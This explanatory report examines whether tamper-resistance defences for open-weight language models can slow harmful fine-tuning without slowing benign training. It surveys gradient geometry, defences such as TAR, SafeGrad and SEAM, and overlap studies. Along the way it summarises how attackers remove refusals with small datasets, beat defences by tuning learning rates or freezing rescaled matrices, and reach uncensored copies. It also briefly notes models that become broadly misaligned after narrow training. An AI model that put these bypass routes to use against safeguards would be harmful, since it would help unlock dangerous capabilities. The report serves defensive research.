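# Whether gradient descent can tell harmful from benign fine-tuning updates

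## What fine-tuning changes, and what a tamper-resistant model must do

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model on a smaller and more specific set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general language model to summarise discharge notes, and a games studio might fine-tune the same model to write dialogue. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and retrain, so nobody needs permission to fine-tune it. People can also retrain it to answer requests its developer taught it to refuse, or to help with work the developer tried to make it incapable of, such as growing dangerous viruses. Researchers call this harmful fine-tuning, and they call fine-tuning for legitimate tasks benign. Many developers would like to release models that are tamper-resistant, meaning that they withstand harmful fine-tuning, and that still learn legitimate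 tasks quickly. One argument is that developers cannot have both, because harmful and legitimate training push the weights in the same directions, so slowing one must slow the other.

### One step of gradient descent

A language model is a very large formula, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in it. Take a formula with only two weights, a and b, which turns two inputs into the output a·x₁ + b·x₂. Both weights start at 1. A training example has the inputs 1 and 2 and the correct answer 5, and the formula gives 3. The loss is a measure of how wrong the output is; with squared error it is (3 − 5)² = 4. (Language models normally use a different loss, based on the probability the model gave to the correct next word, but the steps below are the same.)

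The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Here the slope is −4 for a and −8 for b. Raising either weight a little lowers the loss, and raising b lowers it twice as fast because b multiplies the larger input. Gradient descent updates each weight by subtracting its slope times a small constant called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, a goes from 1 to 1.2 and b from 1 to 1.4, which brings the output to 4 and lowers the loss from 4 to 1. The change in the weights, (+0.2, +0.4), is called the update, as is the total change over a training run. A learning rate of 0.3 would instead overshoot, giving an output of 9 and a loss of 16. The curvature of the loss, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weights change, limits how large a step can be.

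Suppose the same two weights also serve a second task, whose example has inputs 2 and 1 and correct answer 5. The output starts at 3 and the loss at 4, with gradient (−8, −4). The small step taken for the first task moves this output to 3.8 and cuts the loss to 1.44, even though nobody has trained on the second task. If the correct answer for the second task is 1 instead, the gradient becomes (8, 4), and the same step raises the loss from 4 to 7.84. If the inputs are 2 and −1, the step leaves the output unchanged.

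Cosine similarity puts a number on these relations. For two gradients g₁ and g₂ it is

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|),

where the top line multiplies the gradients entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. The value runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). The three versions of the second task score 0.8, −0.8 and 0. To a first approximation, a step on task one changes the loss on task two by minus the learning rate times g₁ · g₂, so the sign of the cosine shows whether learning one task helps or hurts the other. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), a paper on training one network for several tasks, calls two gradients "conflicting" when their cosine is negative.

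Real gradients are much longer lists. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares the gradients of 800 coding examples in this way, using a single layer of a language model, and each gradient has more than 26 million entries. Two random directions in 26 million dimensions typically have a cosine within a few ten-thousandths of zero, so even a cosine of 0.05 can be far larger than expected by chance.

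Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, measured the cosine between the gradient of a user's fine-tuning data and the gradient of a small safety set, made of harmful prompts with safe replies. The cosine was 0.02 when the user data was entirely harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. Harmful data therefore pulls against safety training, but only slightly, since the angle is about 99 degrees and direct opposition would be 180. These measurements compare user data only with the safety set, so they don't show how similar harmful and benign gradients are to each other.

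### Removing refusals and adding capabilities

Harmful fine-tuning can do two different things. One is refusal removal, which trains a model to give harmful answers using knowledge it already has. For example, BeaverTails, a dataset of unsafe questions and answers, includes a question about how to steal from the cash register at work. Llama-2-7b-chat, an older chat model from Meta, refuses most questions like this, although any model trained on much of the web could say something about stealing from a shop. Fine-tuning it on compliant answers gets it to use that knowledge. Refusal removal can take little data or money. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) reviews early demonstrations, including one attack that used only 100 question-and-answer pairs and another that brought the refusal rates of several Llama 2 models close to zero for less than $200.

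The other use of fine-tuning is capability acquisition, which means teaching a model knowledge or skills it lacks, or restoring those it has lost. An example is training a model to find the mistake in a failed laboratory protocol when it previously could not.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried both on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it. OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and scores on general science questions held up. OpenAI then trained it on biology, with a web browser, specialist datasets and a set of published protocols into which another model had inserted errors. The released model scored zero on one free-response biology test only because it refused to answer, and after training it scored above the expert baseline.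 It also improved at debugging protocols but still fell short of the experts. For this exercise, OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

Harmful updates may be harder to tell from benign ones when they teach dangerous capabilities than when they remove refusals. Wallace and colleagues point out that dangerous capability can arise as a by-product of fine-tuning for general science or cybersecurity skills. A legitimate virology course and a malicious one share most of their lessons, so their gradients may well overlap too. The harmful examples used to remove refusals look more distinctive, since they show an assistant complying with requests it ought to decline. However, the review by Rosati and colleagues includes cases in which ordinary, harmless instruction-following examples also weakened a model's refusals.

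The two jobs also seem to respond differently to what a developer leaves out of the original training data. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the current evidence as showing that filtering out a whole scientific domain can build a durable safeguard, but filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not. The evidence on domain filtering is mixed, though. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model's biology scores were about what they would expect from its general ability.

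### Who runs the training

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service keeps the weights on its own machines. The customer uploads examples, the company runs the training, and the customer gets to use the result. Microsoft screens the uploaded examples on its Azure service, stops the job if it detects harmful content above a set severity, and tests the trained model before anyone can deploy it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a similar test in 13 categories, from harassment to instructions for illicit acts; if too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model. (OpenAI is now winding this service down. OpenAI closed it on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and the timetable runs to January 6, 2027.)

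The company can also alter the training itself, as SafeGrad does. At every step, SafeGrad computes the user's gradient and the safety gradient. When their cosine is negative, it removes the part of the user's gradient that points against the safety gradient, then updates the model using what remains plus a contribution from the safety data. When a quarter of the user's examples were harmful, 4.2% of the model's answers to harmful test prompts were unsafe, compared with 53.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on the user's real task, classifying the sentiment of sentences, was about 94% with either method.

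Fine-tuning services are not fully secure. Rosati and colleagues cite attacks that removed GPT-4's safeguards through its fine-tuning interface with as few as 15 harmful examples, or 100 harmless ones. But the company running the service at least sees the data, chooses the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) and can withhold the resulting model.

Once a model's weights are public, the user picks the fine-tuning data, the optimiser and the code, and can delete any filter that came with the model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) sorts defences by whether they act before release, during fine-tuning, or afterwards as a repair. Only defences that act before release help with open weights, because nobody can make users run a modified training loop. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng et al., 2026) builds this constraint into its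 definition of the problem, in which the developer may transform the model once, at step zero, and the user controls every later step.

A developer also cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI reverted a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025 but has no way to recall gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

### Four conditions for a defended model

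Rosati and colleagues (2024) set out what a defence must achieve against an attacker who has full access to the weights and plenty of harmful data, but cannot afford to train a comparable model from scratch. They call a model "immunized" if it meets four conditions.

Resistance comes first. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness, f, and a highest acceptable score, φ. Strong resistance means that the score stays at or below φ however long the attacker trains:

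f(M*ₜ, D_harmful) ≤ φ for every step t,

where M*ₜ is the immunized model after t steps on the harmful dataset. Weak resistance only requires the inequality to hold for some number of steps, which the defender tries to make larger than the attacker's budget allows. The condition applies both to refusal removal and to the learning of a new harmful task.

In practice, researchers work on weak resistance. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them more laborious. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, but Casper and colleagues put the best result at several hundred when other teams attack those defences.

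Much of that gap comes from the attacker's freedom to choose settings. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues retrained a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a defence called TAR and tracked its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. At a learning rate of 0.000001, accuracy rose only from 29% to 31% after 510 steps. At ten times that rate, it reached 64% in about 66 steps. Hossain and colleagues searched over settings for nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences. For every model, they found at least one attack that raised harmful compliance above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth.

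The value of weak resistance depends on who is training the model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish accidental misuse, where slowing harmful training is a useful safeguard, from motivated attackers, who will look for a way around it. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Stability requires the immunized model to perform about as well as the original on a reference set of harmless tasks, before any further training. Generalisation requires a defence built from one set of harmful examples to hold against a different set, because the defender will not have the attacker's data. The different set may come from the same domain, such as other toxic text, or from another domain, which is harder.

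The fourth condition is trainability. If the original model reaches a given level of performance on any harmless dataset in t₂ steps, the immunized model should reach about the same level in t₁ steps, with |t₁ − t₂| no larger than some small tolerance. This is hard to meet alongside resistance, because gradient descent has to be slow on harmful data and fast on harmless data from the same starting point.

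A small demonstration in the paper shows that a model can appear to meet some of the conditions while failing another. Rosati and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat both to give refusals and to do badly at predicting harmful answers, then attacked it with 300 BeaverTails examples. After 75 steps its harmfulness, as GPT-4 rated it on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.22, the same as before the attack. Its loss on ordinary web text had also held up before the attack, so it looked stable. Yet it could no longer learn the harmless task of turning sentences about video games into structured records. The paper's sample answers suggest that the harmfulness score was low because the model had become incoherent, since by step 50 of the attack it was producing strings of disconnected words. A slightly higher learning rate broke the defence, and Rosati and colleagues say the experiment establishes neither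 strong nor weak resistance.

They nevertheless list trainability as optional, because a model that can't learn anything new is still protected against harmful fine-tuning, which may be all a developer wants. But fine-tuning has great commercial and scientific value, and they worry that a release that blocks it would create social pressure to undo the defence among people who mean no harm and only want to train the model on their own task. For released weights this could defeat the purpose, because an attacker can download any unlocked copy that somebody posts. People already post such copies often. In February 2024 Rosati and colleagues searched Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, for the word "uncensored" and got 267 results, many of them suited to fiction and role-play. Casper and colleagues now count thousands of models fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

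## The argument that slowing harmful training must slow legitimate training

The argument that a released model can't be both resistant and trainable has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The gradient depends on the weights, the training data and the loss. The intent of the person doing the training is in none of them.
2. Harmful and benign data produce gradients that share directions, because the model handles both with the same internal representations (the lists of numbers that each layer computes from its input).
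3. The developer of a released model can slow training only by changing how the weights respond along particular directions.
4. So whatever slows harmful training also slows benign training.

Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 2 is an empirical claim that may hold for only some pairs of tasks. Premise 3 is partly a description of open-weight release, where the user controls everything after the download, and partly a claim about what sort of defence anyone can build. The conclusion is ambiguous, since "also slows" could mean by a little or by the same factor. Only a slowdown by the same factor would make tamper resistance useless to a developer who cares about legitimate fine-tuning.

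Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, come closest to stating the argument in full. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update along the main directions of earlier safety training. As they removed more, harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. They describe the projection as "agnostic to intent" and conclude that "improvements in safety come only at a proportional cost to utility". Their heading "No Selective Removal Is Possible" is broader than the experiment supports, because they tested only directions taken from alignment and safety training. They also edited finished updates, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. Their results are therefore more relevant to premise 2 than to premise 3.

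Other researchers deny the conclusion. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed "task blocking", meant to impede adaptation to harmful tasks "without sacrificing performance on desirable tasks". In a small experiment, they largely stopped a language model from learning to identify people's gender while leaving it able to learn to classify their professions. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced the TAR defence, concludes that "strong tamper-resistance can be compatible with benign model editing". Casper and colleagues take a position in between, writing that future work will have to balance removing harmful capabilities against damaging benign ones.

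### One dataset, two purposes

Suppose a vaccine group and a weapons group download the same model and fine-tune it on the same virology papers and laboratory protocols, with the same loss, learning rate and order of examples. At the first step, both groups have the same weights and data, so they compute the same gradient and make the same update. This repeats at every later step, so the two final models are identical. If the groups shuffle the examples differently, their models will differ slightly, but the differences will be unrelated to the groups' purposes. A defence in the weights therefore cannot slow one group without slowing the other.

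Harmful and legitimate users could easily choose the same training data. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a forum post, lists virology protocols and DNA synthesis literature as data that could make an open model much more capable in dangerous areas, and biologists might well use the same data for legitimate work. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a drug discovery system that somebody adapts to create neurotoxins. A company that sells fine-tuning can at least ask its customers who they are, but the developer of an open-weight model can't ask its users, and improving the defence wouldn't change that.

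Developers can still try to separate training runs by their content. The resistance condition in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* already works this way, since it doesn't refer to the attacker's motives. A developer who classes virology protocols as harmful has decided to accept some slowing of vaccine groups' training too. But people with different purposes often want different data. The weapons group may also look for material on making a virus spread more easily, which the vaccine group may not need. A defence could act on that material alone, provided that its gradients differ enough from those of other virology material.

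Developers can also target the behaviour that training produces, which differs from targeting content because harmless instruction-following examples sometimes weaken a model's refusals. A defence that protects refusals might therefore hinder people whose data contains nothing objectionable. Changing the loss can also make the same text produce opposite behaviour. Training normally makes a model better at predicting its data, but reversing the sign of the loss makes it worse, and researchers use this to remove knowledge. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, apply a reversed loss to harmful answers as one part of a defence called SEAM. The reversed gradient points in the opposite direction along the same line, so a defence that makes the weights hard to move along that line slows both the removal and the acquisition of the knowledge.

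### Shared representations and shared directions

Premise 2 runs together two claims, and the first does not guarantee the second. Consider one weight matrix in a language model, at one word of the input. Its gradient is the product of two lists of numbers: the representation coming into the matrix, and an error signal coming back from the loss. The cosine between two such gradients is

cos(g₁, g₂) = cos(h₁, h₂) · cos(e₁, e₂),

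where h₁ and h₂ are the representations and e₁ and e₂ are the error signals. If two examples have very similar representations, with a cosine of 0.9, but nearly unrelated error signals, with a cosine of 0.1, their gradients have a cosine of only 0.09.

The two-weight formula in the previous section behaved the same way. Changing the second task's correct answer from 5 to 1 left its inputs unchanged but moved the cosine between the two tasks' gradients from 0.8 to −0.8. Similarly, a question about stealing from a cash register can be trained with a refusal or a set of instructions as the answer. The representations are the same in both cases until the answers diverge, but the error signals differ.

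Ponkshe and colleagues also compared representations directly and found that harmful prompts and maths problems activate overlapping sets of directions. This supports the first claim in premise 2. We would need separate measurements to know whether the gradients or updates also overlap, and by how much.

### What a developer can change before release

The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* compares building a safeguard into the weights to designing a clock's gears so that somebody with a toolkit can't make the clock show a certain number.

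Weights can affect later training because different sets of weights can give the same outputs but learn at different speeds. Take a formula whose output is u · v · x, with both weights equal to 1. Setting u to 10 and v to 0.1 leaves every output unchanged. The slope of the loss with respect to u is proportional to v, so it falls to a tenth, and a given change in u also has a tenth of its former effect on the output. Learning through u is therefore 100 times slower, and learning through v is 100 times faster. Transformers, the standard design for language models, contain pairs of query and key matrices that multiply each other in a similar way.

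Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give the general rule. Suppose that a developer multiplies the weights θ by an invertible matrix A, chosen so that the loss stays the same whatever the weights are. Gradient descent on the rewritten model then has the same effect as this update on the original:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η P ∇L(θₜ), with P = A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ,

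where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient. In the small example, P multiplies the gradient for u by 1/100 and the gradient for v by 100.

The developer fixes the matrix P before anyone chooses fine-tuning data, so the same P multiplies harmful and benign gradients. This is the strictest form of premise 3. The conclusion also requires premise 2, because P can shrink one gradient and leave another almost unchanged if they point in different directions.

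Some defences slow all training. SpecDef, which Rosati, Zeng and colleagues introduced in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, makes the loss so sharply curved that the model breaks down at any learning rate large enough to teach it something. They write that it "prevents training on all distributions", although they suggest that future versions might act on particular kinds of data. SpecDef would slow benign training even if benign and harmful gradients did not overlap, so this slowing is not evidence for premise 2.

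Premise 3 also leaves out some ways of obstructing an attacker, such as increasing the distance that harmful training has to cover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed hazardous biology from a model's original training data, so that an attacker would have to teach it the subject. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues retrained this model and an unfiltered counterpart on questions about hazardous biology, using plain stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches). The filtered model typically took 150 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions, and the unfiltered one took 125. But rescaling the unfiltered model's queries and keys, which left its outputs unchanged, raised its count to 225 updates. Rescaling the filtered model in the other direction lowered its count to 125. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that the apparent benefit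 of filtering is an artefact of how the weights represent the model. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three random seeds and a limit of 293 updates, but the results do show that missing knowledge isn't the only thing that determines how quickly a model can be retrained. The comparison included no benign task, so it doesn't show whether rescaling would slow legitimate training any less.

Other defences let harmful training proceed but make it ruin the model. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) calls this "self-destruction", and calls defences that try to stop the harmful learning itself "anchoring". It classes twelve of the fifteen defences it reviews as anchoring and three, including SEAM, as self-destruction. SEAM trains a model until its harmful and benign gradients point in opposing directions, so that each step towards harmful answers also raises the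 loss on ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM models can still learn legitimate tasks such as classifying sentiment and solving maths problems. Such a defence doesn't need to slow any training, so the argument as stated doesn't apply to it.

Whether the trap lasts is less clear. The developer arranges the gradients at the released weights, and every later training step moves the model away from those weights. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences against longer attacks than usual. Two of the six were self-destructive, but SEAM was not included. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, although in some it had also lost general ability.

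Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, challenge premise 3 more directly by adding a layer that works as a gate. It blocks the gradient when an example's representation falls in a region associated with harmful data, and otherwise lets it through. No fixed matrix P can do this, because the gate responds to each example separately. However, they assume a "partially protected" setting in which the attacker can't remove, bypass or replace the gate, whereas an attacker with ordinary open weights can delete the layer.

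### The cost of damping a shared direction

For a defence that does work by changing the response along directions, it is possible to calculate roughly what benign training loses. Suppose the developer has found the set of directions that harmful training uses, H, and can multiply all movement in those directions by a factor s between 0 and 1, leaving other movement alone. Split the benign gradient g into a part inside H and a part at right angles to it:

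g = g_H + g_⊥.

The overlap, ρ, is the share of the benign gradient's squared length that lies inside H:

ρ = |g_H|² / |g|².

To a first approximation, an ordinary step of size η lowers the benign loss by η|g|². The defended model moves by −η(s·g_H + g_⊥) instead, which lowers the loss by η(s|g_H|² + |g_⊥|²). Dividing the second reduction by the first gives

benign progress per step = 1 − (1 − s)ρ.

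The harmful gradient lies entirely inside H, so harmful progress falls to a fraction s of its original value. If H is a single direction, ρ is the square of the cosine between the benign and harmful gradients. The figures below are for a defence with s = 0.1, which cuts harmful progress to a tenth.

| Cosine | Overlap ρ | Benign progress kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 99.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 96.4% |
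| 0.5 | 0.25 | 77.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 42.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 27.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |

Because the cosine is squared, a small overlap slows benign training very little. At a cosine of 0.2, benign training loses less than 4% of its progress, even though the gradients are far more alike than two random directions in a large model would be. Squaring also removes the sign, so benign training loses as much progress at a cosine of −0.9 as at 0.9.

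The formula shows how strong premise 2 has to be. The defence slows benign training somewhat if the overlap ρ is above zero, but it slows benign and harmful training by the same factor only if ρ equals 1, as it does when the vaccine and weapons groups use identical data. Between 0 and 1, how much benign training slows depends on ρ. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) likewise treats success as a matter of degree, comparing how much harder a defence makes the harmful task with how much harder it makes the task the model originally trained on.

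The evidence against this conclusion comes mostly from tasks that we would expect to overlap little with the harmful ones. The TAR researchers defended a model against training on hazardous biology and chemistry, then fine-tuned it on economics. Its economics accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on the hazardous subjects rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The model could still learn economics, but these figures don't show how much faster an undefended model would have learned it, or how well the defended model would have learned vaccine research.

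*DETER* (2026) describes a method that suppresses a subject during a model's initial training. Moderate suppression made medical fine-tuning considerably harder with a relatively small loss of general performance. Beyond a certain point, more suppression reduced general performance much further and added little resistance to fine-tuning. This trade-off concerns what the model can do at release, though, not how fast it learns harmless tasks afterwards.

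The formula is only an illustration, and even a very small model departs from it. Suppose the first task in the previous section's two-weight model is harmful and the second is benign. The cosine between their gradients was 0.8, so with s = 0.1 the formula predicts that benign training will keep 42.4% of its progress. At a learning rate of 0.05, an ordinary step on the benign task cuts its loss from 4 to 1. The damped step cuts it from 4 to 2.48, a reduction about 51% as large. The results differ because the formula treats the loss as linear and ignores its curvature.

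Over many steps, the error can go the other way. If a benign loss curves equally in all directions and ρ = 0.04 at the start, the 96% of the loss that depends on undamped directions disappears at the usual speed. The remaining 4% depends on damped directions and takes about ten times as long to remove, so the defence noticeably slows only users who need to remove that last 4%.

H is also unlikely to be a single, fixed direction. If ten harmful directions are at right angles to one another, and the benign gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with each, ρ rises to 0.4 and benign progress falls to 64%. A developer may have to cover many directions, because blocking only some leaves others available. *Safety Anchor* (2026) makes this criticism of defences that constrain a model's internal state, arguing that the space of weights is so large that the optimiser can find other routes to the harmful capability.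 The developer may also be unable to damp exactly the chosen directions. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues point out that the only matrices P available are those that the model's symmetries allow, such as the trade between queries and keys.

The slowdown also depends on how the user trains the model. Multiplying the learning rate by ten would cancel a damping factor of 0.1, unless it made training unstable in the undamped directions. If the developer has rescaled only the queries and keys, a user can freeze those matrices and train the rest, whose gradients are unchanged. The rule for P also holds only for plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, which cancels part of the damping. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues found that SpecDef at low strength could even speed up training with adaptive optimisers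 such as Adam.

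## How much harmful and benign updates overlap when measured

Damping harmful directions can also hinder benign fine-tuning. How much it does depends on ρ, the share of a benign gradient's squared length that lies in those directions. Researchers have measured several related, easily confused quantities in real models, and some results about "overlap" appear to contradict each other because the researchers measured different things.

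### Single gradients, whole updates and conflict with safety

The simplest measurement is the cosine between the gradients of single examples or small batches. These cosines can be close to zero even when two kinds of training have a lot in common, because much of each gradient reflects the wording of one example. Suppose every harmful and every benign gradient contains the same shared part, of length 1, plus a part specific to that example, of length 4 and at right angles to everything else. The cosine between a harmful and a benign gradient is then 1/17, or about 0.06. Averaging 100 gradients of each kind shrinks the specific parts to length 0.4 but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the cosine between the two averages is 1/1.16, or about 0.86. A training run adds up many gradients, so it behaves more like the averages. The formula in the previous section predicts that cutting harmful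 progress to a tenth would reduce benign progress by less than 1% at a cosine of 0.06, and by about two thirds at 0.86.

Another approach is to compare whole updates after training has finished. A weight matrix turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. Any update to it is a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and adds one direction to the output. Singular value decomposition finds these pieces and ranks them by size. Researchers can then take the main output directions of two updates and measure how much the subspaces they span overlap.

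Comparing whole updates reduces the noise from single examples, but comparing only their subspaces discards information. An update and its reverse have the same subspace, so they overlap completely. Two updates that add the same direction to the output in response to unrelated inputs also overlap completely, even though their cosine is zero. A large subspace overlap therefore doesn't imply a large ρ.

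SafeGrad compares a user's gradient with a safety gradient, which measures how much the update conflicts with refusals, not how much it resembles harmful training. About half of all pairs of unrelated gradients would have a negative cosine, and so count as conflicting, by chance. *NeuronGuard* (2026), which describes another defence, reports conflict in "a large fraction" of fine-tuning steps, but this is weak evidence of real opposition unless the fraction is well above half.

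*MorphAct* (2026) provides a baseline for comparison from a model that controls robots. Gradients from different tasks had a negative cosine similarity in about 48% of comparisons. Gradients from the same task did so in 39% to 43%, so a task often appeared to conflict with itself. The paper also tested single training steps on each of 65 tasks. Every step lowered the loss on its own batch, but the typical step raised the loss on 32 of the other 64 tasks.

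A cosine that keeps the same sign throughout training is more informative. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced SafeGrad, found that the cosine stayed negative throughout a run in which a quarter of the user's data was harmful. The conflict may also be uneven across the model. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measures it separately for each attention head, the small units that move information between words. A single cosine for the whole model could hide strong conflicts between safety and general ability in a few heads.

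### The safety-subspace study

Ponkshe and colleagues directly compared harmful and benign updates in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 maths problems from the MetaMathQA dataset and, in a separate run, on 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails. They measured utility by accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school maths. To measure harmfulness, they used GPT-4o-mini to score the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5.

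They wanted to know whether some set of directions in the weights is specific to safety. To find candidates, they subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, which had been through the developer's safety and instruction training. The top k output directions of this alignment update formed the candidate subspace. They then calculated how much of a later fine-tuning update Δ falls inside it:

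energy kept = |PₖΔ|² / |Δ|²,

where PₖΔ is the part of the update in those k directions. This has the same form as ρ, with the directions of alignment training in place of those of harmful training. The ratio rose in a straight line with the number of directions, for maths and harmful updates alike, and random directions captured just as much. By this measure, neither kind of update favours the directions of alignment training.

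Those directions did affect behaviour more, though. When Ponkshe and colleagues applied only the part of the harmful update that lay in the top half of the directions, the harmfulness of Llama-2 7B rose from 1.74 to 2.61. A random half raised it to about 2.1, and the whole update to 3.41. For the maths update, the top half raised accuracy from 20% to 26%, a random half to 25% and the whole update to 30%. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect, whatever the training is for.

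They describe the boost as equal for helpful and harmful behaviour, but in their figures for three of the five models, including Llama-2 7B, the advantage over random directions was roughly two to three times as large for harmfulness as for maths, measured as a share of the full update's effect. The accuracies are rounded to whole percentage points, so this is only a hint that the directions might be somewhat more important for safety.

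The experiment closest to a real defence used the mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers. The table shows the effect of keeping only the part of the mixed update that lies in the top half of the alignment directions. Each cell gives three scores (before fine-tuning, with half the directions, and with the full update), followed by the share of the full change that remained with half the directions.

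| Model | Maths accuracy | Harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13%, 25%, 37% (50% remained) | 2.80, 3.05, 3.60 (31% remained) |
| Llama-2 7B | 20%, 25%, 30% (50% remained) | 1.74, 2.15, 3.08 (31% remained) |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61%, 65%, 73% (33% remained) | 1.47, 1.69, 1.99 (42% remained) |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74%, 75%, 81% (14% remained) | 1.30, 1.60, 1.96 (45% remained) |

(The table leaves out Qwen-2.5 1.5B because the paper gives two different accuracies for it, 52% and 55%.)

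Maths performance and harmfulness both fell in every model, but not in proportion. The Llama models lost more of their harmfulness, while the Qwen models lost more of their maths performance. The choice of directions doesn't seem to explain the better result for Llama, since a random half of the directions gave Llama-2 7B almost the same scores. A developer couldn't have used the alignment directions to remove the harmfulness and keep the maths performance.

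The editing procedure itself may have caused part of these losses, which makes their size hard to interpret. When 99% of the directions were kept, Qwen-2.5 7B retained only 57% of its maths gain and 56% of its added harmfulness, whichever 1% was removed. Removing a random 1% of an update should have little effect. Rounding may be responsible for this part of the losses, since the models' weights were stored at 16-bit precision.

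Ponkshe and colleagues then asked whether a safety subspace might exist somewhere else. They compared the main directions of the maths, harmful and alignment updates in pairs, using a measure called mode subspace overlap:

overlap = |Q₁ᵀQ₂|² / min(k₁, k₂).

Q₁ and Q₂ hold the k₁ and k₂ main output directions of the two updates, enough to account for a chosen share of each update's squared length. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces spanned by these directions are at right angles and 1 if one lies inside the other. Random subspaces score max(k₁, k₂)/d on average, where d is the number of outputs. With 4,096 outputs and subspaces of 400 and 1,000 directions, chance gives 0.24, so a raw score is hard to interpret without this baseline.

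All the pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, and the maths and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, because both change safety, though in opposite directions. They were not the pair with the most overlap in any layer of any model.

That result might instead be explained by the maths and harmful runs having started from the same weights and used the same settings, whereas the alignment update came from the developer's own training. But Ponkshe and colleagues also ran the comparison on base models that they had trained only on safe answers. There the maths and safety updates overlapped most, which a shared starting point can't explain, because the maths run began where the safety training ended. They got consistent results with another method of safety training in one small model.

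The study is good evidence against a simple safety subspace, but weaker evidence that harmful and benign gradients point the same way. The overlap measure compares only output directions, so in the earlier formula for a single word, it captures similarity between the error signals and ignores the incoming representations. The study also covers only linear subspaces, one useful task, models of up to 7 billion weights, and harmful data that removes refusals.

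It has no comparison between two benign tasks either, so we can't tell whether maths overlaps more with harmful answers than with, say, coding. *PMOPD* (2026) gives figures for benign pairs, but in a different kind of training, where a model learns from several teacher models. The similarity between the 16 main directions for maths, code and reasoning was only 0.13 to 0.15. Those figures use a different formula, so we can't compare them directly with the results of Ponkshe and colleagues.

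In the models' activations (their internal representations), two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with maths problems. But results about activations don't always carry over to weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concerns models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow task. Blocking a certain subspace in the activations throughout training eliminated the misaligned answers, although the model also stopped learning the narrow task. Blocking the same subspace in the weight gradient left 26.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7% without blocking. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a subspace that controls behaviour in the activations may not help much with a defence that works through the weights.

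### Gradient plots of an undefended model

Wang and colleagues, who developed the SEAM defence, plotted gradients from 100 batches of harmful BeaverTails data and 100 batches of Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. The gradients came from a single weight matrix in a middle layer of Llama-2 7B. The plot's two axes come from principal component analysis. The first principal component is the direction in which the gradients vary most, and the second is the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation.

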